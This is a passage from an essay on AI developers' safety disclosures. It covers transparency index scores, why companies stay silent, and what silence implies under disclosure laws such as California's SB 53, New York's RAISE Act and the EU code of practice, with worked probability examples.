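Outsiders also can't check much of what developers publish. Only IBM released enough code and prompts for others to repeat its risk tests, and no company did so for tests of its safety measures. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that official reports were true. To the extent that nobody can check these reports, they are cheap talk. This makes the published safety claims less reassuring, and it also makes silence about safety less damning.

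Finally, developers may disclose little because few of their customers notice or care. The four companies in the transparency index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68. Companies that serve both businesses and consumers averaged less than half that, and the two that mainly serve consumers scored lower still. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks. The companies differ in other ways too, but we would expect this gap if disclosure depends on attentive readers.

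How companies respond to requests is stronger evidence. When the index first requested reports from companies, in 2024, they published new information on about 17 of the 100 items on average. In 2025, the requests led some companies to reveal how they protect their weights. If a company publishes a fact as soon as researchers ask for it, it can't have had much to lose by publishing it. But the companies that cooperate may be the ones with the least to lose, so the same request might not persuade the rest.

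An audience may also care only whether a company is unusually bad. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all scored near the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues think that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If so, these companies resemble the systems in the access decision that had already met the requirement and had no reason to prove more.

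The evidence mainly suggests that developers stay silent about data and computing power because disclosure is costly, and about much of the rest because demand for it is weak. An overseer shouldn't assume the worst about a silent developer in either case. When demand is weak, a large customer or a regulator could get more disclosure just by asking for it and rewarding a good answer. They would have to offer a larger reward, protect the information or make disclosure compulsory when disclosure is costly.

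### When the law requires an answer

Several laws now make some disclosure compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and a report with each new model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The Future of Life Institute also lists an Illinois law, SB 315, among those in force or on the way. Congress could still override state rules. According to The Next Web in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have overridden some of them, though the company said it would rewrite that part.

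In the European Union, duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and penalties apply from August 2, 2026, according to Wan and colleagues. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Meta must still follow the law, so its refusal to sign is weaker evidence than a refusal to disclose would be.

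If a law requires a developer to publish a document, such as a safety framework, and the developer hasn't, an overseer can conclude that it is in breach without the unraveling argument. But outsiders may not know whether the law applies. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and only two of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how many they had used. Suppose a model has an even chance of being above the limit, 90% of developers obey the law when it applies, and developers below the limit publish nothing. The chance that a missing document is a breach is then about 9%.

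Incidents are different because a developer may have none to report. Suppose one developer in five has a serious incident in a given year.

| Share of incidents that developers report | Chance that a silent developer had an incident |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 0% |

When developers obey a duty to report bad news, their silence is good news, the reverse of the inspection example. Silence is more reassuring when the authorities enforce the duty well and developers look for incidents. A company that doesn't monitor its systems may report nothing because it never noticed any incidents.

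The law also has to define clearly which events companies must report. US companies have to tell investors about some kinds of events only if they judge them to be *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider them important. A company that reports no AI failures may have had none, may be breaking the rules, or may have decided that its failures weren't important enough. Strauss and colleagues propose a dedicated entry for AI incidents on the 8-K form, with official guidance on which ones are material. They model it on a 2023 rule that gives companies four business days to report cyberattacks.

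Often only the regulator can draw these inferences. California keeps individual incident reports confidential and plans to publish anonymous summaries from 2027, so the public can't tell a developer that reported an incident from one that had none. In Europe, developers that sign the code agree to include a model's system prompt in a formal report on the model. Google DeepMind, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed, but the Future of Life Institute found no public system prompts from any of them. They may still have disclosed the prompts to the regulator.

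SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can see that something is missing, and the state may later be able to check the stated reason. When a developer discloses voluntarily, it can omit the same information without any sign that it existed.
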